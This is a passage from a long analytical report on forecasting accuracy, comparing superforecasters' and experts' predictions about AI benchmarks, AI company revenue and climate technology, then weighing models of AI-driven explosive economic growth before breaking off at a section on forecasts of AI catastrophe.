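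As with century-sized leaps, a critic who rejected every startling forecast would in effect have followed the no-change rule, scoring well on average but missing the few large changes.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The same participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the domain experts' $3.50. Direct air capture removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

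The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Adjusting every expert forecast toward less change, to correct for enthusiasm, would have improved the forecasts on hydrogen but worsened those on the MATH benchmark.

The no-change rule would have been almost exactly right about direct air capture, because the world's plants were already removing about 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022. Forecasters had reason to expect more, since companies had announced much larger plants and the US Congress passed generous subsidies for both technologies in August 2022, during the tournament. But neither had yet produced any growth, and large plants take years to build. AI benchmark scores, by contrast, were already rising fast, and a developer could raise them again by releasing a new model.

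The choice between the trend and the status quo therefore depends first on the quantity's own history. A forecast that a steadily rising quantity will stop rising needs a reason, as does a forecast that a flat one will take off. Neither rule helps much with the Olympiad medal. AI had never won one, so there was no trend to extend, and assuming no change would have meant predicting no medal right up until AI won one.

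### Base rates or ignorance of the field

The AI misses have two plausible explanations. Superforecasters may have relied too heavily on the long record of disappointment in AI, or they may not have known how quickly the field was moving. Either would make forecasts too low, so the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The teams' written reasons seem to support the first explanation, but the passages about the long view come from questions on human-level AI, and people may have reasoned differently about MATH. The experts' better results seem to support the second, as do the outdated figures that many participants used for training costs. But experts may have done better because they were more enthusiastic, and expert knowledge did not help with hydrogen. Knowing the field was also not enough to predict the four AI results, since experts gave them only about a one-in-four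 chance on average.

Superforecasters have since revised their views more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two rounds of a survey in which people rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. In the later round, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. People who gave great weight to 75 years of history should have moved less, which slightly favours the idea that the superforecasters had lacked information. But someone who started from a low base rate and applied Bayes' rule to strong evidence could have moved just as far.

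Researchers could brief half of a group of superforecasters on recent AI results and see whether that half's forecasts then matched the experts'. If they did, ignorance of those results would be the better explanation for the two groups' disagreement.

### Later forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned an earlier AI tournament with prize money on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto looked at where each result fell within the range the crowd had forecast, much as Theising and colleagues did with company sales. Overall, the results were spread evenly, with no sign of bias, but this hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power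 and in the number of research papers.

Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from the overestimates. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers rarely used for AI, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also not very good. About 70% beat a guess that treated every value in the range as equally likely, and the average score was well below Metaculus's usual level.

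At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked people to forecast that year's AI results, and Epoch AI scored the answers. Most of the 421 respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
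| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

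The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. Two were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores, to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so respondents who saw the updated figures had less change left to predict. The largest miss was on Cybench, by 20 points. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that many had argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

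A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is probably impossible because the maximum scores on its seven tasks average 1.82. They could have caught this quickly by comparing their forecasts with that limit.

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that at the end of 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 hard problems, so the 2026 forecast was about three problems below the result. That gap shows the forecast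 was too low, but it is a poor measure of how many years ahead of the forecast AI was.

The panel was also too cautious about the research group METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In April and May 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and found a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, which the experts spread over more than three years, although one new model had just doubled the horizon.

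In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last or progress would return to the old rate, so Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the two. These forecasts matched neither trend, although averaging is a natural way to combine a base rate with recent evidence. A forecaster who can't choose between two trends needs a range wide enough to include both.

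The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

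### Why early scoring favours high forecasts

The best score on a benchmark can rise but never fall, so a forecast for December 2026 can prove too low in April but can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Much of the recent evidence for underestimation comes from scoring forecasts early, including Todd's comparisons for 2026 and the panel's results on time horizons. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 respondents in the AI Digest survey, published new forecasts in January 2026 and scored some of them five months before they were due. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Cotra's forecast for time horizons looked clearly too conservative by early March.

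These forecasts were too low, but they are not a fair sample of all the forecasts made for 2026. Epoch AI's scoring is more representative because it waited until the end of 2025 and covered every question in the survey. It shows a smaller error on benchmarks than the early scorings do.

### Revenue and the wider economy

The respondents' largest error in 2025 concerned revenue, which was nearly twice their median forecast. Part of the problem was that the survey's starting figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, closing only about a fifth of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so a forecast that continued the trend would also have been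 too low.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined run rate of $90 billion at the end of the year, and it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over research unusually quickly, put the largest AI company's run rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

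Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $105 billion in August. To reach that forecast, it would have had to more than double in under five months, and OpenAI's has barely grown since September.

Forecasts for the economy as a whole have been more accurate than those for AI revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. A forecaster could be wrong by half about AI companies' revenue and still be nearly right about GDP, because $105 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP.

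In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts of economic indicators, such as the share prices of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the error. Most of those questions were settled before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of how well people could forecast the revenue boom that followed.

### Forecasts that were too high

Several groups of optimists overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the survey's respondents had noted that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. The median forecast was 88%, but the best single model in 2025 scored 80.9%. The many models Epoch AI has run on the test have together solved 87% of its problems, so the forecast was close to the practical limit.

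*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a change that the scenario expected to take a year takes 16 months. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its market value was behind. Some shortfall was to be expected, because the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median expectation.

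Todd found that AI company leaders were also somewhat too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. Their errors were still smaller than those of the researchers who didn't expect a famous proof until 2054.

### A trend line for forecasting skill

People have tried to forecast AI's forecasting skill, and the results allow a direct comparison between judgment and a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters on questions about real events. It uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

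In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cited two public guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The election forecaster Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* then extrapolated from the trend in scores. The best model's score had improved by 0.015 in a year, from 0.117 to 0.102, and superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. At that rate, closing the gap would take 0.017/0.015, or 1.1 years from October 2025, which gives a date of about November 2026. The interval around that date ran from January 2026 to November 2027.

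Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster in the panel's February 2026 survey expected AI to pass superforecasters on this benchmark by 2028. It also objects to how the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the survey. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that models had probably caught up, about four months before the date projected by the trend line and well within its interval.

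A separate contest had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points a year earlier. If the two teams were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

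If the trend continued at 0.015 a year, the best model's score would reach zero in 2032, which would mean predicting every event correctly with complete certainty. Some events are unpredictable, so the improvement has to slow before then, but nobody knows at what score.

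## Forecasts of explosive economic growth

Forecasters have been more accurate about GDP than about AI companies' revenue, mainly because AI has so far had little effect on GDP. Some researchers expect that to change and think AI could cause explosive growth, in which world output rises by at least 30% in a year, about ten times today's rate. Critics reply that no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast. This objection looks strong if we consider only growth since 1950, but weaker if we consider the last 10,000 years. Neither period included machines that could do almost any job.

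### The record that explosive growth would break

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. Its conclusion gives a more cautious figure of at least 10%. That figure multiplies a chance of at least 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of at least one in three that such AI then causes explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, thought explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all the work that people do. Their estimate assumes that such AI exists, so the matching figure in Davidson's report is the one in three, not the overall 30%.

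Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only if world output exceeds its highest earlier value by 30%. This excludes a quick recovery from a disaster that halved output. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the world economy has grown about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years.

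Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in his essay *This Can't Go On* that world economic growth has generally stayed between slightly below zero and about 7% a year.

| Economy | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Richest countries, output per person, average over 150 years | About 2% |
| World, average since 1900 | About 3% |
| World, fastest years | About 7% |
| China, sustained while catching up | About 10% |
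| China, fastest single years while catching up | About 15% |
| Explosive growth | 30% or more |

Some small countries have grown faster than China. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022, after oil companies began pumping from its offshore fields. But Guyana imported equipment and expertise and exported the oil, and China could copy technology from richer countries. The world as a whole has no outside economy to trade with or copy from, so both cases make a global boom look more likely than it is.

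World growth rates since 1950 show no upward trend, so they are roughly exchangeable, and the rule for records from the start of this report applies. With about 75 past values and 75 years left until 2100, the chance that some year sets a new record is about one in two. But growth of 7.5% would set one. The rule doesn't cover how often a new record would be double the old one, and past growth rates provide little evidence about this either, since they have all been between slightly below zero and 7%.

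### Growth over ten thousand years

Davidson argues that people in the past who expected growth to stay within its observed range would have been wrong repeatedly. World output grew by about 0.3% a year in 1400 and by about 3% in 1900, and both rates were higher than any before them. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern continued, the next tenfold rise, to 30%, would take decades.

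This is a fair reply to anyone who treats 7% as a ceiling, but it is less helpful for predicting when growth will speed up. By Davidson's dates, the last tenfold rise took about 500 years. In most of those years, someone who expected growth to stay near its current rate for the next few decades would have been right.

Economists have described the acceleration in two ways. In 2000 Robin Hanson divided the history of output into three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with growth in each roughly a hundred times as fast as in the one before. On this view, a fourth period could begin suddenly, with little warning in the data. In 2020 David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, instead fitted one smooth curve to world output since 10,000 BC. The curve steepens until it reaches infinity in 2047. According to Davidson, the median first year of explosive growth in Roodman's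 model was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

The curve already overestimates growth. It implies that the world economy should now be growing about 7% a year, but growth averaged about 3.5% over the two decades before Davidson wrote. This is a better objection than the impossibility of infinite output, because any model can be useful within limits and fail outside them. When Davidson adjusted the model to start from the actual growth rate, it predicted explosive growth about 40 years later. The curve for Royal Navy ships failed in a similar way, soon after it had made the Great Eastern look ordinary.

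Estimates of output around 5000 BC are also very uncertain. Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BC and 1500, and may instead have risen in one large step around the Industrial Revolution. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise such a step. Ben Garfinkel, who studied the evidence at greater length, disagreed with Davidson's view that growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

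Some evidence for a long acceleration doesn't depend on estimates of ancient output. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by original population. This fits the theory that more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain the same ranking.

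If that feedback drove the acceleration, it also explains why the acceleration stopped. From about 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Growth has been roughly steady since then. Erdil and Besiroglu turn this into a base rate. Growth sped up about thirtyfold, or one and a half factors of ten, before it met this one obstacle. A version of Laplace's rule then gives a 40% chance that a new obstacle appears before growth speeds up another tenfold:

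1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 0.4.

They treat this as a starting point and lower it after looking at the possible obstacles. There is only one past obstacle to count, so the figure could easily be much higher or lower.

### What changes if machines can replace labour

The main argument for explosive growth concerns this lost feedback. Economists often describe output with a production function, such as

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7,

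where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents reflect the rough shares of income that go to capital and to workers. If labour stays fixed and capital doubles, output rises only 1.23-fold (2^0.3), because there are too few people to use the extra machines. Each new round of investment adds less, and growth fades.

If capital and labour both double, output doubles, since one could build a copy of every factory and staff it in the same way. The same technology would suffice, because any number of factories can use a design at once. Better technology would raise output further, although ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology, A, by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25.

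The table shows what happens when every input that investment can increase has doubled.

| What investment can increase | Output afterwards | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.23 times | Fades |
| Capital and technology | 1.54 times | Fades, unless the population grows |
| Capital and labour | 2 times | Stays constant |
| Capital, labour and technology | 2.5 times | Speeds up |

Investment cannot produce more adult workers, so the modern economy belongs in the second row. AI that could do any job would move it to the last row, because companies could build workers as they build machines. Output would then rise faster than the inputs, so investing the same share of output would add proportionally more machines, and the next doubling would come sooner. Before 1880, labour also grew along with output, but through births.

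This acceleration happens when the exponents on everything investment can increase add up to more than 1. Technology contributes 0.32, so capital and AI labour together have to contribute more than 0.68. Capital contributes only 0.3 today. If land, or another input that nobody can make more of, had an exponent of 0.2, capital and AI labour would still contribute 0.8 and growth would speed up.

Growth could be explosive even if technology stood still. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that investment buys both machines and AI workers, and they work out how cheap an AI worker has to be for the economy to grow 30% a year. Rearranged, their result is

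growth = 30% × s × (150,000 ÷ c)^0.7,

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and c is the cost of an AI worker in dollars. They estimated c from the computation that the human brain performs, which they took as 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 chip prices this came to about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20% would be enough for 30% growth.

This result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If matching a person takes ten times as much computation, which is within the range of estimates, growth at the same savings rate is only 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robots, though they mention that an industrial spot-welding robot costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If the stock lost 30% of its value each year, an economy would have to save about 40% of its output, as some East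 Asian countries have done.

Chips, however, get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu use a halving time of 2.5 years, which would cut the cost of an AI worker's computation to a tenth in a little over eight years. Robots may get cheaper too, but nobody knows how fast. The model therefore supports explosive growth much more strongly several decades after AI matches human workers than in the first year.

### Tasks that stay slow

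In these models AI can do everything or nearly everything. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that if some essential tasks remain hard to improve, those tasks limit output, however cheap the others become. If software can design a house in a second but the builders still need six months, buyers wait about six months.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much output could rise in such an economy. They assumed that AI makes the automated tasks practically free and that all workers move to the remaining ones. The increase depends on how easily people can substitute one task's product for another's. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if tasks are needed in fixed proportions.

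| Share of tasks that only people can do | Rise in output, elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity of one half more realistic than one third, because studies of how easily American firms replace labour with capital find values between 0.45 and 0.87. They also think a quarter is a high estimate for the share of tasks left to people. Even with a quarter of tasks left and an elasticity of one third, output would rise eightfold. Growth would be explosive if this took less than about eight years. Over 40 years, it would average 5.3% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown for long but far below the 30% that counts as explosive.

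The bottleneck argument then becomes a question of timing. Economists who expect slow automation point to physical work, which may need far more data and computing power than office work. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because they hold everything else back. If companies automated 1% of tasks every year, growth would start slowly and become very fast as the last tasks were automated. This final surge depends on automation eventually reaching nearly every task, and it would not happen if automation stopped at 90%.

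The figures in the table also assume almost unlimited AI labour. If AI supplied only nine times as much input to each task as people do today, output could rise at most tenfold even with full automation. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the number of Americans with jobs.

Some tasks may stay human because customers want a person. Chess programs play better than any champion, but people still pay to watch champions. Erdil and Besiroglu judge that such tasks make up 5% to 10% of the economy. People could also spend a larger share of their income on human services as everything else gets cheaper, and the model allows for that.

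William Nordhaus, another economist, listed seven patterns that American data on productivity, wages and capital should show if information technology were leading to explosive growth. According to Davidson, five were moving the wrong way or not at all, and the other two were moving so slowly that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100. Davidson considered this a good reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040, but the data ended in 2014, before the current AI boom.

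Davidson also considered the objection that no part of the economy was growing at anything like 30% a year. This is no longer true, as AI companies' revenue has more than tripled each year since 2024. But many small industries grow very fast for a while without changing the growth rate of the whole economy, and so far AI has not changed it either.

### Energy, construction and regulation

Growth has physical limits, but they are a long way off. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If energy use rose in step with output, 30% growth could continue for 26 years before it needed all of that sunlight. Collecting all of it would be absurd, since farms and forests need some, but 1% would be enough for about nine years. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable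 land. If each dollar of output always takes up the same area, that leaves room for 16 years of 30% growth.

These limits don't rule out a single year of explosive growth, which is enough to meet the definition. They do suggest a boom would be short unless people learned to produce much more from the same energy and land. Neither calculation accounts for such improvements, which have been large in the past.

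The speed of construction is a more immediate problem. Factories, power stations and chip plants take years to build, and an economy growing 30% a year would have to double its stock of them every two to three years. China's economy grew about half that fast in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think twice China's rate is plausible if AI helps with the building. They also calculate that delays of a few years between spending and results would lower growth only slightly. Davidson notes that some companies grow 30% a year under human managers, but they can hire from other companies and buy from suppliers with spare capacity, which a whole economy can't do.

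Governments could also hold AI back by restricting large training runs, interpreting copyright law strictly, or requiring a person to approve what AI does in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu expect most such rules to fail because so much money is at stake. Their main precedent is Britain's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s.

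The precedent applies to only some kinds of regulation. Britain was trying to stop other countries from getting the technology, not to limit its use at home. A government can much more easily make a hospital keep a doctor in charge than keep a technology from other countries, because it already licenses both the hospital and the doctor. Rules like that would raise the share of tasks that only people may do, and so act through the bottleneck in the table above. But every large country would have to keep such rules for decades to prevent explosive growth. A country without them could grow much faster than the rest, though it would have to become a large part of the world economy before world growth reached 30%.

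Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge five unlikely and four very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Someone could find every objection weak and still think explosive growth is no more likely than not. As an illustration, if each of the five had a 15% chance of preventing it and each of the four had a 3% chance, and they were independent, the chance that none did would be only 39%. The obstacles are probably not independent, though. AI that is good at solving problems would help with several of them at once, which raises the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth.

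### What forecasters and economists expect

Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament estimated the chance that world output would exceed its previous high by more than 15% in some year before 2100. That threshold is half the 30% used to define explosive growth and about twice the highest world growth rate on record. Hadshar reports the median answers from the tournament and from a follow-up survey that did not reward accuracy. In the survey, participants answered the same question again and also estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15% growth.

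| Group | Tournament, by 2100 | Survey, by 2100 | Survey, "transformative AI" by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) |
| All experts | 19% | 10% (58) | 16% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) |

Only five AI experts answered in the tournament, so their 25% is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think. Only ten experts answered both times, and their median in the tournament was 16.9%, lower than the 19% for all experts who took part.

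In the last two columns, all three groups gave the earlier date the higher probability, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The AI experts' median was three times as high when the question mentioned AI as when it mentioned only growth. Many respondents probably judged the growth question by how extreme 15% sounded, and the other by what they expected AI to do. The superforecasters' figures are low for both questions, but the difference between 3% and 10% shouldn't be read as the result of careful calculation.

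The same survey asked for the chance that AI able to cheaply replace human labour would exist by 2070. The median answer was 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. Dividing the median chance of 15% growth by these figures gives a rough estimate of the chance of such growth if the AI arrives, which is 29% for superforecasters and 64% for experts. The estimate is rough because a ratio of medians is not exactly a conditional probability, but the superforecasters seem to have doubted both that such AI would arrive and that it would have this effect. Their 29% is close to Davidson's one in three.

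A newer survey separates the two questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and others between October 2025 and February 2026 how fast the American economy would grow. Respondents also forecast growth if AI progress is "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in the five years to 2050.

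| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. Even if it happens, the typical economist expects that twenty years after machines overtake people at most tasks, growth will be no faster than it was in the United States in the 1990s, which is far below explosive growth. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, but median forecasts don't show this.

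The economists' reasons matter more than the number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that several of them doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none had done so before. This argument relies on the historical record, which includes no developed economy with machines that could replace most workers. The economists also gave specific causes of slower growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population, trade wars and political instability slow growth. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55% in the rapid scenario.

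Delays in adoption explain low growth in 2030 better than in 2050. Costs can't explain the low forecasts for 2050. An AI worker that costs as much as a person adds little to growth, but if the price of computation kept halving every two and a half years, it would fall more than 200-fold between 2030 and 2050. Someone who accepts the rapid scenario and still expects 3.5% growth therefore has to believe in lasting bottlenecks. The economists may be right that such bottlenecks exist, but the lack of a precedent for explosive growth doesn't establish it.

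The survey is limited evidence of what economists think. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed it, perhaps because it took about eight hours. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, though the researchers adjusted for this. They found that long-run forecasts differed mostly because respondents disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

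Karger and colleagues also collected estimates of AI's effect on growth. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects realistic near-term adoption to add about 0.07 percentage points a year. In a 2025 projection made with the Penn Wharton Budget Model, AI makes GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. Anton Korinek, by contrast, has modelled an economy in which AI can do almost any job and productivity grows more than 18% a year.

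The low estimates and Korinek's are for different kinds of AI. Acemoglu counted the tasks that AI could profitably take over soon and multiplied by the savings, so his result doesn't apply to AI that can do every task. Averaging 0.07 and 18 would therefore be a mistake. A forecaster needs a probability and a growth rate for each kind of AI.

### Two checks against a ceiling

People who reject explosive growth usually assume that growth will continue at 2% or 3% a year. Karnofsky tested this assumption with the same kind of arithmetic. At 2% a year, the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be

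1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. The galaxy contains at most about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, a deliberately high estimate that treats all its mass as hydrogen. People could not leave the galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's.

The table gives the time until the economy reaches one of today's world economies per atom.

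| Yearly growth | Years until the limit |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8,100 |
| 3% | 5,400 |
| 10% | 1,700 |
| 30% | 610 |
| 100% | 230 |

Steady growth therefore can't go on indefinitely, and the present rate is temporary too. Karnofsky concludes that growth will eventually slow to a stop, speed up first, or end in a collapse. But the 8,200-year calculation is compatible with 2% growth for the next thousand years, so it gives no reason to expect a change before 2100. It only rules out treating steady growth as the natural state of an economy and requiring a special justification for every other forecast.

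The number of atoms doesn't strictly limit GDP either, because GDP doesn't count atoms. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* considers the argument that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. For example, a better film can use no more matter than a worse one. But sustaining growth this way for 8,200 years would require multiplying the value people get from each atom to a degree that is hard to imagine, and Karnofsky thinks running out of new ideas and resources is much more likely.

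A version based on energy avoids the problem with units. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would equal the energy the whole Sun gives off within 1,400 years, and that of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500. Energy use can't exceed the energy available, so it can't grow forever, but economic output could keep growing after energy use levelled off.

The second check has a much nearer date. It extends You and Bye's calculation that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They also note that within four years it would match the amount the world economy grows each year. That comparison is more useful because it shows when the trend would start to affect world growth.

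Suppose that every dollar of AI revenue is new output, the rest of the world economy grows 3% a year, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic keeps tripling from its August 2026 level.

| August | AI revenue (trillions) | World output (trillions) | World growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.1 | $120 | |
| 2027 | $0.3 | $124 | 3.2% |
| 2028 | $0.9 | $128 | 3.5% |
| 2029 | $2.8 | $134 | 4.4% |
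| 2030 | $8.5 | $143 | 7.2% |
| 2031 | $26 | $165 | 15% |
| 2032 | $77 | $220 | 34% |

On these assumptions, a forecast that AI revenue will triple every year for six more years is also a forecast of explosive growth. World growth would still look normal in 2028, after two more triplings, but it would match its record in 2030, reach the tournament's threshold in 2031 and pass 30% in 2032. Anyone who accepts these assumptions but rules out explosive growth by 2032 should therefore expect AI revenue to stop tripling before then.

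The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. AI might add more to its customers' output than they pay for it, which would make growth faster. Or companies might pay for AI out of money they now spend on wages, and produce no more than before. Workers receive about half of the world's income, so replaced wages could in principle account for all the AI revenue in the 2031 row without any extra growth. They could not account for the 2032 row, because $77 trillion would be more than all the world's wages.

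## Choosing a comparison for AI catastrophe

People who argue about explosive growth agree to measure it by world output. There is no agreed comparison for the forecast that AI will kill everyone or take control of the world, because nothing like it has happened before. Each side proposes its own, and the resulting starting probabilities range from less than 0.01% to more than 80%. The forecasts also vary widely, partly because forecasters have different events in mind.

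### Forecasts of extinction and takeover

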